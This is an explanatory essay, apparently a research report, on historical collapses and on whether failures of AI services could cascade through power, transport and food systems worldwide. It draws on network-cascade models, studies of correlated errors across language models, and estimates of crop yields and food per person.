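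Lower taxes may not be the main reason that people grew taller. Willem Jongman and colleagues found in 2019 that Romans became shorter as the population grew, even though their diet improved, and blamed diseases that spread through crowding and trade. Kemp also counts the move away from crowded cities among the benefits of collapse. To the extent that disease was the cause, people grew taller because there were fewer of them and they travelled less, which is a much grimmer reason than lower taxes.

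Burial customs also complicate the comparison. Wealthy Romans often cremated their dead, while people before and after them more often buried theirs, so the Roman skeletons may come disproportionately from the poor. Jongman's team considered this explanation and rejected it, but the question remains open. The comparison can also miss a short disaster, because archaeologists usually compare skeletons from long periods before and after a collapse, and thirty terrible years in between would hardly change either average. People born a century later may have been taller because so many people had died in the collapse.

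Ward-Perkins makes a different case against the cheerful view, based on what people owned. In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), he argues that even humble Romans had used well-made pottery, tiled roofs and coins, and that these became scarce across much of the West. In Britain, the economy became simpler than it had been before the Romans came. Roncone lists pottery, coinage, population size and literacy among the measures of Rome's collapse. Most of these losses are unlikely to show in bones. A farmer could eat more meat and catch fewer diseases while living under a poorer roof, with cruder pots and no market for his surplus.

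Evidence from Egypt's First Intermediate Period, which followed the fall of the Old Kingdom around 2181 BC, does not depend on height. Ordinary people's tombs became richer and more common, and grave goods once reserved for the elite spread to others. Egyptologists call this the "democratisation of religion". The change may mean that commoners had more wealth, that old restrictions on burial had lapsed, or both.

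*Goliath's Curse* cites the *Admonitions of Ipuwer* as confirmation. These poems complain that poor people are gaining beds and tombs while noble ladies suffer. But Kemp also calls them propaganda, written by scribes paid by later pharaohs. A scribe who wanted to discredit an age of weak pharaohs had reason to exaggerate both the disorder and the rise of the poor, so the tombs themselves are much better evidence than the poems.

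Ordinary people probably gained from collapse in some places, but the evidence mostly concerns survivors and their descendants. It is also stronger evidence that they ate well than that their lives were good overall.

### The Americas after 1492

The peoples of the Americas did not have the protection that distance or slowness gave people elsewhere. Davies treats their fate as the classic case of a civilisation-ending crisis that came from outside without warning. Columbus's arrival led to invasions and epidemics that destroyed societies across the continent. Smallpox and measles often moved faster than the invaders, and Davies says they reached the Mississippian peoples of North America before any European did. The highest estimates put the loss at 90 percent of the population.

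This case might not count as a collapse under some definitions. Wismayer reports that Kemp describes the Spanish overthrow of the Aztec ruler in 1521 as a handing over of empire, with new masters taking control of an existing hierarchy. If enough of that hierarchy survived, the overthrow might count only as a change of rulers under Tainter's definition, even though it happened during one of the deadliest events in history, while under the needs-based definition this was plainly a collapse. A historian who studies only losses of complexity could therefore exclude the worst case and conclude that premodern collapses were fairly mild.

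The Americas also complicate the idea that separation kept people safe. An ocean had shielded their inhabitants from the crises of Europe and Asia, but it had also kept out those continents' diseases, so almost nobody had immunity when ships crossed it.

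## Working out whether failure would stay regional or spread worldwide

Ancient collapses stayed regional because other regions got little of what they needed from the society that fell. People may expect other regions to carry on in the same way if one part of today's world failed, but regions might now depend on one another, so that a failure in one spreads to the rest, or on the same AI, so that they all lose it at once.

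### Separate crises and a single crisis

In the third century AD, almost every large state from the Atlantic to the Pacific was in trouble. Rome went through half a century of civil war, the Han dynasty fell in China, and the Parthian Empire in Persia and the Kushan Empire in India and Central Asia both came to an end. Davies says the four crises had natural causes in common, epidemics and a changing climate, but he counts them as separate because the empires were too loosely connected for one crisis to contribute to another. The western half of the Roman Empire suffered most, the eastern half and Iran less, and China least.

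Much the same happened in the fourteenth century over a larger area. Plague struck both China and Europe, but only China had runaway inflation as well, and its Mongol dynasty fell.

The seventeenth century is harder to classify as a regional or worldwide crisis. Geoffrey Parker and other historians see a single "General Crisis", in which revolts swept Europe in the 1640s while China was also in turmoil. Cold weather hurt farming societies everywhere, gunpowder armies pushed up taxes, and global trade routes could spread economic disruption between continents. Davies accepts these common causes but still sees separate crises, because most people's food and goods came from nearby.

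He uses two measures to decide when the world became a single system. "Widening" is growth in the area over which people trade, invest, travel and exchange ideas. "Deepening" is growth in the share of all activity that takes place on that scale. In his example, a trading region starts with 5 percent of production and consumption tied to long-distance trade and ends with 60 percent. The region is no larger, but people who would once have lost a few luxuries if trade broke down would now lose most of what they use. The Roman Empire deepened in this way. By the early third century, most goods its people consumed, including pottery and olive oil, came from an empire-wide system.

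By the seventeenth century, connections between regions reached much more of the world but had grown only slightly stronger. Davies thinks the first undoubtedly global crisis came in 1914–1945.

The same two measures apply to AI. A chatbot that people in a hundred countries use to draft letters is wide but shallow, because its users could write the letters themselves. A controller that runs every water pump in one small country is narrow but deep. Only the failure of a system that is both wide and deep could stop essential services around the world.

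### Why the next collapse might be global

Tainter reached a similar conclusion in 1988 through a different argument. He argued that a society can collapse only where no neighbour is strong enough to take it over. If the Byzantine Empire had broken up, the Persians would have taken it over. The Maya and Mycenaean states were clusters of rivals, and each had to match the others' spending on armies and administration or risk conquest, so they all exhausted their resources together.

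Complex states now cover almost all the world's land. A country in danger of collapse will therefore come under a neighbour's rule, depend on support from a major power or an international lender, or make its own people pay to keep the state going. Tainter concluded that no country can collapse alone any more and that the next collapse will be global.

Tainter's argument concerns states that exhaust their resources over generations. An AI failure could happen while every government was solvent, so the argument gives little reason to expect such a failure to spread. It is more relevant to what other countries would do afterwards. Gilbert reports in *Fragile & Impermanent* that Tainter has since said global connection lets societies support neighbours in crisis but also makes total global collapse possible. Tainter adds that humanity tends to "muddle through".

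Davies thinks integration makes collapse less likely but much worse if it happens. A connected world is richer and more inventive, and its healthier parts can support the rest. It is also more complex, and the pursuit of efficiency removes the spare stock and capacity that would absorb a shock. He compares this with great-power wars and financial panics, which have become rarer but far more destructive.

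Davies also warns that a small yearly risk adds up. If the chance of a global collapse were a constant p each year, the chance of at least one in n years would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A risk of 0.1 percent a year gives about 10 percent over a century and 63 percent over a thousand years. The formula assumes that people never learn to lower the risk, which is doubtful given how many crises he credits them with solving since 1720. Since no global collapse has ever happened, both halves of his claim rest on reasoning and comparison. The step from connection to wider damage matters most for AI, and researchers can at least model it.

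### How failure passes between systems

A cascade is a failure that spreads from one system to another because the second depends on the first. The best-known model is in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009), which *Nature* published in 2010.

The model has two networks with the same number of sites, for example a power grid and a communications network. Each power station depends on one particular communications site for control, and that site depends on the station for electricity. Links join the sites within each network at random. A site works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network.

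Suppose that each site has four links on average and that half the power stations fail, along with their partners. The equations then give this sequence:

1. Some surviving stations have lost their connection to the main grid and stop too. About 40 percent of the original stations still work.
2. The communications sites that relied on those stations go down and cut off others. About 25 percent of sites still work.
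3. The stations that relied on those sites stop, and the grid breaks up further. About 13 percent still work.
4. Too few sites are left to form a connected network, and almost nothing works.

In a power grid that did not need the communications network, the failure would have stopped at the first step, leaving 40 percent of stations running. Smaller shocks do much less harm. If 30 percent of stations fail at the start, about 56 percent of sites in the coupled networks are still working when the failures end, compared with 65 percent in a grid on its own.

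A threshold separates the two outcomes. With k links per site on average, a single large random network holds together as long as more than 1/k of its sites survive the initial shock, while two networks that depend on each other need more than 2.4554/k. With four links per site, the single network can lose almost 75 percent of its sites before it fragments, but the coupled pair can lose only about 39 percent. As the damage grows, the working part of a single network shrinks gradually to zero, while that of the coupled pair drops abruptly from 31 percent of sites to zero at the threshold. A later review, *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), treats this abruptness as the sign that the networks have become vulnerable.

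Hubs, meaning sites with many links, make a single network more resistant to random failure because most random failures miss them. They have the opposite effect when two networks depend on each other, because a hub may rely on a poorly connected site in the other network and fail with it. This is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a cloud provider is robust because it is large.

A very small failure can trigger a widespread one. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) models a case in which one power station fails, the servers it powers go down, and the stations those servers control shut down in turn, until more than half the system is down. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013) describes research that traced a real blackout to a similar process, in which communications switches lost power and substations then lost the communications that controlled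 them.

According to the same paper, real power grids and communications networks are not random, unlike those in the model. In the simple version of the model, sites also have no backup. If a station can run on local controls when it loses its link, the cascade stops there. The 39 percent figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of an actual country's breaking point, though mutual dependence can reasonably be expected to lower that point.

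The model also doesn't show that a cascade would spread worldwide. No power line joins North America to Europe, so a blackout in one could reach the other only through another connection, such as finance, shipping or an AI service that both use.

### How separate systems fail together

Common-mode failure occurs when separate systems fail at the same time because they share a component or a weakness. The failure doesn't have to spread from one system to another. Two hospitals on different continents can lose the same AI service in the same minute, even if they have never dealt with each other.

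Suppose a hospital can switch between three AI suppliers, each of which is down 1 percent of the time. If their failures are unrelated, all three will be down together for about 32 seconds a year. But if a tenth of each supplier's downtime comes from failures at one data centre that all three rent, they will be down together for nearly nine hours a year, about a thousand times as long. Adding a fourth supplier that used the same data centre would hardly help.

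*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that when a group of AI agents is built on one underlying model, a fault in that model reaches all of them at once. Spare agents and better monitoring reduce the risks peculiar to each agent, but only prevention reduces this shared risk. The paper's numbers are illustrative, so it explains how the risk arises but not how large it is. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents in financial markets, where similar behaviour can leave a risk in their combined trading that no amount of diversification removes.

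People often compare shared AI to farming, where planting a single crop raises the risk of losing the whole harvest. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against accepting this comparison too quickly. They study decisions such as hiring and lending, and doubt that using one algorithm everywhere makes the same people more likely to lose out everywhere. Their doubts apply only partly to essential services, because a water company, unlike a job applicant, also has to worry about whether the algorithm runs at all.

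A better reason to be cautious about the farming comparison is that one shared system with excellent engineers may fail less often than ten poor systems. Sharing a system could make failures rarer but larger, and Davies makes the same claim about the world as a whole.

### What AI services have in common

Businesses now use hundreds of AI models from dozens of providers, according to Chen (2026) in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* For the study's largest experiment, Chen took 67 models from 21 providers out of the catalogue of OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests on to many AI firms. A customer who reached these models only through OpenRouter could lose access to all 67 if OpenRouter failed.

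The computing underneath is less varied. Pendleton and colleagues describe the systems behind daily life as concentrated in "a handful of massive cloud companies", and say that several large outages have already demonstrated the risk. These companies divide their data centres into regions. If a region fails, the damage should be limited to the services it hosts, unless services elsewhere rely on it for something like checking passwords. Customers often find it hard to learn whether such dependencies exist.

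According to SC Media, the advocacy report that called for AI to become critical infrastructure warned that frontier AI companies and computing resources are concentrated in the United States. It argued that a single attack on the AI "stack", the layers of hardware and software that AI runs on, could cascade across several industries. That claim is a forecast, and the report was making a case for federal protection.

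If a factory that makes AI chips stopped work, models already in service would keep running, and the harm would build up as machines wore out and companies could not replace them. A faulty update to widely used software could disable machines in many countries within hours. Relying on a few chip-makers therefore threatens recovery more than current service, while relying on common software threatens both.

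Market share alone would not show how far a failure would spread, because many of a company's customers may be able to operate without it. A more useful figure would be the number of essential services in each country that would stop if a particular cloud region or piece of software failed.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Shelby worries about silent failures, in which a model keeps running but gives bad answers. An operator might catch these by consulting a second model from another company, but only if the two models tend to make different mistakes.

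Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes. Accurate models often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models that had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by random guessing. Among 349 models that had answered 12,032 questions, pairs did so 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. If that continues, models will become less useful for checking one another's answers as they improve.

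Studies from 2026 mostly point the same way, although they measure different things:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that errors rise and fall exactly together. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the 90.5 percent of the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions.
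- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) asked models to judge which of two answers was better. Errors correlated at 0.42 between frontier models, the most capable ones, from different providers. Between frontier models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the figure was only 0.07.
- *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some confident mistakes, but the test had only 46 questions and its main comparison was not statistically significant.

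The forecasting figure probably overstates the problem. When something surprising happens, every sensible forecaster misses in the same direction, whether or not they think alike. The range for humans also comes from separate research, so the comparison is rough.

Chen measured how often every available model gets the same question wrong, which is closer to the feared worldwide failure. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 maths questions, or 5.2 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. The rate was 7.9 percent for computer code and 12.7 percent for graduate science questions without multiple-choice options. No method of choosing among the models' answers can help when all of them are wrong.

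Chen also proves that the correlation between pairs of models, which most studies report, does not determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two of them, on four equally common kinds of question. In one arrangement, all three are right on the first kind and exactly two are wrong on each of the others, so they never all fail together. In another, all three are wrong on the first kind and exactly one is wrong on each of the others, so they all fail together a quarter of the time. The correlation between each pair is zero in both cases. In Chen's maths test, a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted joint failure on about 2 percent of questions, less than half the actual rate.

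Models can sometimes fail together without sharing a flaw, since a question too hard for the best model will usually be too hard for the weaker ones. Kim and colleagues' finding is stronger evidence of a common weakness, because difficulty alone doesn't explain why two models would choose the same wrong answer. A tempting wrong option might explain it, though, and could mislead people as well.

None of these studies measures how often AI services stop working at the same time. Two models can make all the same mistakes and still run in different buildings on different power supplies. The results matter most for a plan to replace one AI with another, because a second supplier protects well against an outage but much less well against a mistake, especially if both suppliers sell frontier models.

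### From a failed AI service to a failed power supply

Several things have to happen in turn before an AI failure leaves people without electricity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that evidence for one step in such a chain is not evidence for the whole chain. Some of the steps here have much stronger support than others.

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An AI service or its cloud host stops | Pendleton and colleagues point to several large cloud outages | Observed for cloud services |
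| Power or water control fails because its AI fails | Pendleton and colleagues say this "might" happen | Conjecture |
| Trains, ports or road traffic stop because their AI fails | Operators use AI to coordinate traffic, but staff may be able to take over | Conjecture on a national scale |
| A blackout disrupts communications, which then disrupts the grid | *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* describes a real case | Observed, as researchers reconstructed it |
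| A blackout stops water pumps and electric trains | Ordinary power cuts do this | Observed |
| Loss of power, water or communications stops AI data centres | AI needs all three to run | Known dependence |
| The failure returns to the grid through AI and spreads across continents | Extrapolation from the steps above | Conjecture |

The evidence is strongest for what would happen after a blackout and weak for the claim that an AI failure would cause one. An AI failure would cut the power only where AI runs the grid and the operators either have no working fallback or cannot switch to it in time.

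An attacker might cause a regional failure to spread worldwide. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) writes that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are learning to monitor their control systems. He says state-backed hackers are already mapping the control loops that run physical equipment. Lee heads Dragos, which sells security for such systems, so he has a commercial interest in the warning. Hackers who have mapped a control loop also have not yet shown that they can use AI to shut it down.

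If AI does become essential to power supply, the loop in the last row of the table would resemble the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, because the grid and the AI would depend on each other. Operators could break the loop by keeping controls that work without AI or by giving the data centres that run the grid's AI their own power supply.

### Why the failure might stay partial

The division between American and Chinese AI is probably the strongest barrier to a worldwide outage. The two countries' leading companies build separate models and run them largely in separate data centres, so a failure or government order that stopped American services would not necessarily stop Chinese ones. The affected region might then have little to do with distance, since a port in Poland and a hospital in Brazil that rented American AI could fail together while a factory in Shenzhen kept running. The division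 protects less against mistakes that both countries' models make. In Chen's pool, leading Chinese models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi failed along with the American ones on the hardest questions.

Open-weight models offer a different kind of protection, because a water company that has downloaded one can run it on its own machines without an AI provider or an internet connection. The low error correlation of 0.07 in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* suggests that such a model could also catch mistakes that a second frontier model would miss. However, the frontier models in that test were more accurate, so the backup might do the job less well. It would also need suitable chips, electricity and staff who had practised switching to it, since a copy that nobody has tried to run is what Shelby calls a "fictional" fallback.

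Having several competing providers helps only if they have capacity to spare. Suppose three providers can each supply 100 units of computing and are each running at 80 percent of capacity. If one fails and all its customers move to the other two, those two face demand for 240 units but can supply only 200, so a sixth of the demand goes unmet. They would then have to ration their service or risk failing too, in which case the customers' move would have spread one company's outage to all three. Governments could limit the damage by deciding in advance that hospitals and utilities get computing before people making videos.

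Uneven adoption of AI is also a barrier to the spread of failure. A town whose waterworks runs on older automatic controls would keep its water while a neighbour that had handed everything to AI lost its supply. This barrier would shrink as AI spread and would mostly be gone in a fully AI-dependent world. Even now, a country that uses little AI is protected from common-mode failure but not from a cascade, because it could lose its imports if AI-run ports or payment systems failed abroad.

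Essential services would fail on every continent at once only if a fault got past all of these barriers. A flaw in software common to American, Chinese and locally run systems might cause this suddenly, or a long outage might spread slowly as trade and payments broke down. Neither has happened, and the available evidence suggests that a wide but patchy failure, with some countries and sectors still working, is considerably more likely than a total one.

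## Estimating how many people could still be fed

Most Romans grew food, so they could keep eating after the empire fell. Most people today buy their food, so if the normal supply stopped, their survival would depend on how much food others could still grow and whether it reached them.

### Who farms today

About nine in ten Romans farmed. In 2023, 916 million people worked in farming, forestry and fishing, or 26.1 percent of the world's workers, according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Employment indicators 2000–2023 (July 2025 update)* (2025). That is about one such worker for every nine people alive. The Roman figure includes farmers' children and the modern one covers only people in work, but this difference can't explain such a large gap.

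The share of workers in agriculture varies widely around the world average. In Burundi it was 85.9 percent in 2021, close to the Roman share, according to FAO's *Employment indicators 2000–2021* (2023). In the European Union it fell from 5.2 percent to 3.9 percent in the ten years to 2023, according to Agroportal's *Key figures on food chain*. A lesson from Rome about people falling back on their own fields might therefore still apply in Burundi but hardly at all in Belgium.

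Where people live is a poorer guide to whether they could feed themselves. UN DESA's *World Urbanization Prospects 2025* (2025) puts 45 percent of people in cities, 36 percent in towns and only 19 percent in rural areas. By countries' own definitions, 58 percent are urban, mainly because national statistics count as rural many places that the UN classes as towns, especially in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Many people in those places may farm. Towns are the most common type of settlement in Uganda and the United States, while rural areas are the most common type in France, where few villagers live off the land.

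Farmers in rich countries aren't self-sufficient either. A wheat grower with 200 hectares produces far more than a family can eat, but buys seed, diesel, fertiliser and usually bread.

### Why city people could not simply go back to farming

The first obstacle is land. In *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, Boyd and Wilson (2025) studied Palmerston North, New Zealand, a city of 91,800 people, which is close to the median size for cities worldwide. They used aerial images to measure its gardens, parks and other open ground, then worked out which crops would feed the most people. If residents planted all of it, mainly with peas, they could feed about a fifth of the city. Feeding everyone else would take at least 1,140 hectares of potatoes on nearby farmland.

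Feeding one person in Palmerston North, New Zealand, would take roughly 155 square metres of potatoes at the yields of modern mechanised farming. The city is a favourable case because it has farms at its edge and mostly detached houses with gardens. Worldwide, UN DESA puts the built-up area at 63 square metres per person, and much of that is under buildings. Feeding Jakarta's 42 million people at the New Zealand rate would take about 6,500 square kilometres of potatoes, a square 80 kilometres on each side. Maya cities, which had fields between the houses, were better placed to feed themselves than almost any large city is now.

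Seed would also run short. Many farmers in industrial countries buy seed from large companies every year instead of saving their own. Most maize grows from hybrid seed, which companies breed for a single high-yielding season. Seed saved from this crop may do badly the next year, and there may not be enough seed from traditional varieties to plant all of today's cropland.

A shortage of tools and draft animals would also limit how much food people could grow. A person with a spade can manage a vegetable plot, but a wheat field needs a plough and something to pull it. One draft animal can work about 7 hectares. Most modern cattle, however, are bred for meat or milk and have never worn a harness. Some smallholders still know the old methods and could teach others, but few of them live in the countries that would need them most.

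The growing season might be the hardest constraint. If shops in northern Europe ran out of food in October, even a skilled gardener who dug up a lawn immediately would harvest almost nothing before the following summer and would need several months of food from somewhere else.

### How far harvests might fall

The best available estimates of lost harvests come from research on global catastrophic infrastructure loss, a modelled scenario in which electricity and industry fail across most of the world for a year or more. Proposed causes include an extreme solar storm, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, coordinated cyberattacks and a pandemic deadly enough to keep essential workers at home.

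This research models the loss of electricity and industry, not of AI. An AI failure would lead to this extreme case only if it took down power grids on several continents and kept them down, and the evidence that this could happen is weak. *How catastrophes impact access to food* is by ALLFED, a non-profit that looks for ways to feed people after global disasters. It mentions AI as something that could make hackers more dangerous, which is a risk from working AI rather than from AI failure.

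Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, made the first detailed map of how harvests would change. They covered maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, which together supply 57 percent of the calories people eat. They divided the world's cropland into squares about 9 kilometres across at the equator and used data on seven things that affect yield in each square:

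- nitrogen from fertiliser and manure
- pesticides
- the share of cropland with irrigation
- whether farmers use machinery
- temperature, moisture and soil, as three separate measures

No global map of farm machinery exists, so they inferred its use from how farmers till the soil. They then fitted a generalised linear model for each crop, a form of regression that suits quantities such as yields, which can't fall below zero. With μ as the expected yield in a square, the x terms as the seven factors and the β terms as the strength of each effect, the model is:

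ln(μ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

The logarithm means effects multiply. Losing all machinery cuts soybean yields by 36 percent, leaving 64 percent. If losing another input cut yields by 25 percent, losing both would leave 0.64 × 0.75, or 48 percent, of the original yield. For maize, irrigation had the largest single effect, at 40 percent.

The researchers fitted the model to 80 percent of their data and checked it against the rest. The fit was best for maize and weakest for soybeans. For rice, the model oddly predicted that yields would rise by more than 10 percent without pesticides, so its predicted losses for rice are probably too small.

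They then changed the inputs to match the disaster. In the first year, electric irrigation pumps stop, and fertiliser and pesticides fall to about a tenth of normal because farmers have only leftover stocks. Tractors keep running, since the world holds about 147 million tonnes of diesel above ground and farms use about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. People slaughter most livestock for food, so there is less manure. From the second year there is no fuel, manufactured fertiliser or pesticide, and farmers rely on draft cattle and their manure.

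| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

Soybeans do well at first because they take nitrogen from the air and farmers still have tractors, but they do much worse when the tractors stop.

The most intensively farmed regions lose the most crop yield. North America and Oceania lose about 30 percent in the first year and 48 percent later, while Europe and South America lose about 25 percent and then 44 percent. In parts of Central Europe the loss reaches 75 percent. Asia loses about 32 percent on average over the two phases. Africa loses the least, about 26 percent, because most of its farmers already use little fertiliser or machinery.

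The African result is less certain than it looks. The model tends to overestimate yields where they are already very low, so it can miss losses on poor fields. Where it predicted a larger harvest after the disaster, the researchers counted the change as zero. They also had to discard many African squares because they lacked data on pesticides and machinery. Even a small percentage loss can be deadly for a family with little food to spare.

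The real losses would probably be larger, because the model leaves out seed supply, crop varieties, farmers' skills, the health of draft animals and the movement of people fleeing their homes. It also assumes that someone can make and distribute hand tools, and that farmers still receive what fuel and fertiliser there is. Some omitted factors, such as better crop rotations, could reduce the losses, but Moersdorf and colleagues expect most of them to increase the losses. An earlier estimate, based on pre-industrial farming, put the fall at about 60 percent.

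The method also tends to underestimate how much food would be lost. It compares farms that use machinery and fertiliser with farms elsewhere that don't, but farmers who have never owned a tractor already have the seed, animals and know-how that a farmer whose tractor ran out of diesel last month lacks. The model is therefore better at estimating yields from established low-input farming than harvests during the chaotic years of changing over.

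### What would happen to imported food

A country that loses half its harvest might try to import more. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, modelled how trade in the same four crops would change. Their model is a network of countries linked by how much grain each sent to the others in 2022. They took the yield losses for the years after stocks run out from Moersdorf and colleagues' data and cut every country's exports by the same proportion as its yields. If a country's wheat yields fall by 30 percent, each of its customers receives 30 percent less wheat from it.

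On this basis, most countries lose 25 to 50 percent of their food imports, according to the paper's summary. The detailed results show somewhat smaller losses for wheat and rice, at 20 to 30 percent for most countries, although some in Africa and Europe lose 40 to 60 percent of their wheat imports. Most countries keep roughly the same trading partners. Losses are widespread because the biggest exporters tend to farm intensively, so their harvests fall the most. Russia is a partial exception, since its wheat depends less on fertiliser.

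Jehn and colleagues describe these losses as a minimum. The model leaves out export bans, price changes, and meat and fish. It also assumes that ships, ports and lorries can still carry the grain, although the scenario involves losing fuel and most transport.

Export bans could matter more than the fall in yields. Suppose a country grows 100 tonnes of wheat, eats 80 and exports 20. If its harvest falls by 30 percent, in the model it exports 14 tonnes and keeps 56 at home, where people need 80. A real government would probably stop exports altogether, which would still leave the country 10 tonnes short. Importers would then lose all 20 tonnes instead of 6.

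Only about 17 percent of the world's cereals are traded internationally, according to the OECD's *Cereals*, so most grain would stay in the country that grew it even if trade stopped. But losing that trade would affect countries very unevenly. About two-thirds of countries are net food importers, and some could not feed their people for long without foreign grain.

The yield and trade results are not independent. The trade model uses the yield model's output, and two researchers who have been affiliated with ALLFED worked on both papers. If the yield estimates are too low or too high, the import losses will be wrong in the same direction.

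### From yields to food per person

A rough calculation shows what these losses would mean for what people eat. FAO's *World Food Situation* (2026) forecast in November that the world would produce 2,999 million tonnes of cereals in 2026, of which 552 million would be rice. Moersdorf and colleagues' later-phase losses are 35 percent for rice and 48 percent for wheat and maize. If other grains such as barley fare like maize, the harvest falls to about 1,631 million tonnes:

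(552 × 0.65) + (2,447 × 0.52) ≈ 1,631

A kilogram of grain contains about 3,500 kilocalories. A normal harvest divided among 8.2 billion people provides about 3,500 kilocalories per person per day, and the reduced harvest provides about 1,900.

According to the OECD, about 40 percent of cereals are used directly as food, and most of the rest goes to animal feed, biofuel and industry. The OECD also estimates that 14 to 15 percent of production is lost or wasted. The table applies a 15 percent loss to each case.

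| Kilocalories per person per day from cereals | Normal harvest | After stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Whole harvest, before losses | 3,500 | 1,900 |
| People eat 40 percent | 1,190 | 650 |
| People eat all of it | 2,980 | 1,620 |

If farmers kept using grain for animal feed and fuel as usual, cereals would supply only 650 kilocalories per person a day. Diverting all of it to people would raise that to about 1,620. A rationed diet might average 2,100, so the remaining 480 would have to come from soybeans, potatoes, vegetables and other foods, whose harvests would probably also shrink. The diet would be tight and monotonous, and slightly smaller in practice because farmers would need to save some grain for planting.

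Diverting grain from animals to people would feed more people because animals turn grain into food inefficiently. Project Drawdown's *We could feed 14.5 billion with today's cropland. Why aren't we?* estimates that it takes eight to ten calories of feed to produce one calorie of chicken or pork, and 33 to produce one calorie of beef. Much of the grain that people could divert is maize. In the United States in 2020, 35 percent of maize went to feed and 31 percent to biofuel, while people directly ate less than 2 percent, according to World Resources Institute's *The World Is Growing More Crops — but Not for Food*.

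A separate count of all crops gives a similar result. Project Drawdown estimates that today's crops contain enough calories for 14.5 billion people, and that about half of those calories are available as food. A 48 percent fall would leave enough for about 7.5 billion people if they ate everything, or 3.8 billion if only half were still available as food. The first number is slightly below the present population and does not allow for waste.

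The answer depends heavily on the assumed fall in yields. If yields fell by 60 percent, as the older estimate has it, and people ate all the cereals left after losses, cereals would supply about 1,190 kilocalories per person per day, about as much as they do now. But people now get the rest of their diet from meat, dairy, oil, sugar and other crops, and most of those would be scarce. A global famine would be very hard to avoid, however well governments shared out the grain.

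### Why cities could go hungry while the world has enough

Some people can go hungry even when a country grows an average of 2,100 kilocalories a day per person. A country of ten million might grow exactly that much. If two million of them live on farms and eat 2,500 each because they work hard by hand, 2,000 each is left for the eight million in the cities. If the country can move only half of this surplus, people in the cities get 1,000 each, and the rest rots in barns.

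Farmers might also choose not to sell. If payments had stopped working, or if there was little to buy with the money, a sensible farmer would keep extra grain in case the next harvest failed. People in cities could then starve even if no food had been stolen or destroyed. ALLFED notes that famines often happen because the people who most need food can't get it for financial or political reasons, even though it exists.

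A mild version of the transport problem is visible now. In November 2026 FAO expected world wheat trade to shrink by 8.6 percent in the 2026/27 season, as supply or logistical problems reduced shipments from every major exporter. Wheat was piling up in Russia and Ukraine because exports were disrupted. World cereal production was the second highest on record.

An AI failure would probably be more likely to cause hunger by stopping deliveries than by reducing harvests. If AI came to schedule trains, run ports and clear payments, losing it could stop deliveries even while tractors, fertiliser plants and power stations worked normally. The harvest might be close to normal, in which case the predicted falls of 35 to 48 percent would not apply. People would need a way to move and pay for food without AI within days or weeks, much sooner than they would need to learn to plough with cattle.

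Premodern cities faced the same problem on a smaller scale. The residents of Rome who depended on state grain were a tiny part of the empire's population, and many could move to the countryside, where most people already farmed. If 45 percent of humanity tried to move there, they would find too little spare land, seed or housing, and they might eat the food that farmers needed to last until the next harvest.

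### Stocks, rationing and other foods

The estimates so far assume little human ingenuity beyond eating animal feed. Grain stocks would help first. FAO expects world cereal stocks at the end of the 2026/27 season to be around 970 million tonnes, or 32.4 percent of annual use, which is about four months' supply at normal rates. If only people ate this grain, at 2,100 kilocalories a day and with 15 percent lost, it could feed everyone for about five and a half months with no other food. Moersdorf and colleagues cite a range of four to seven months for global reserves.

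Stocks would last much longer if people used them only to top up a poor harvest. In the calculation above, the same grain could fill the gap of 480 kilocalories a day between 1,620 and 2,100 for about two years. Perfect sharing between countries is the least realistic assumption in this calculation.

*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (Richards, 2025) estimates that US food stocks could feed the whole population for 21 to 22 months from September, when they are lowest, just before the main harvest. Stocks in December could last almost 70 months. Both figures assume rations of 2,100 kilocalories a day, much less waste and no crops used for animal feed or fuel. Richards chose the United States partly because it stores far more food per person than most countries, so the estimates should not be applied to a city-state that imports its grain.

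Farmers could also switch to crops that feed more people per hectare. Boyd and Wilson cite earlier work on New Zealand, which found that feeding the country on a single food would take 642,000 hectares for milk, 117,000 for wheat or 84,000 for potatoes. Moersdorf and colleagues keep each crop where farmers grow it now, so their estimate leaves out this gain. But potatoes are heavy and don't keep as well as grain, so they are more useful grown near a city than a thousand kilometres away.

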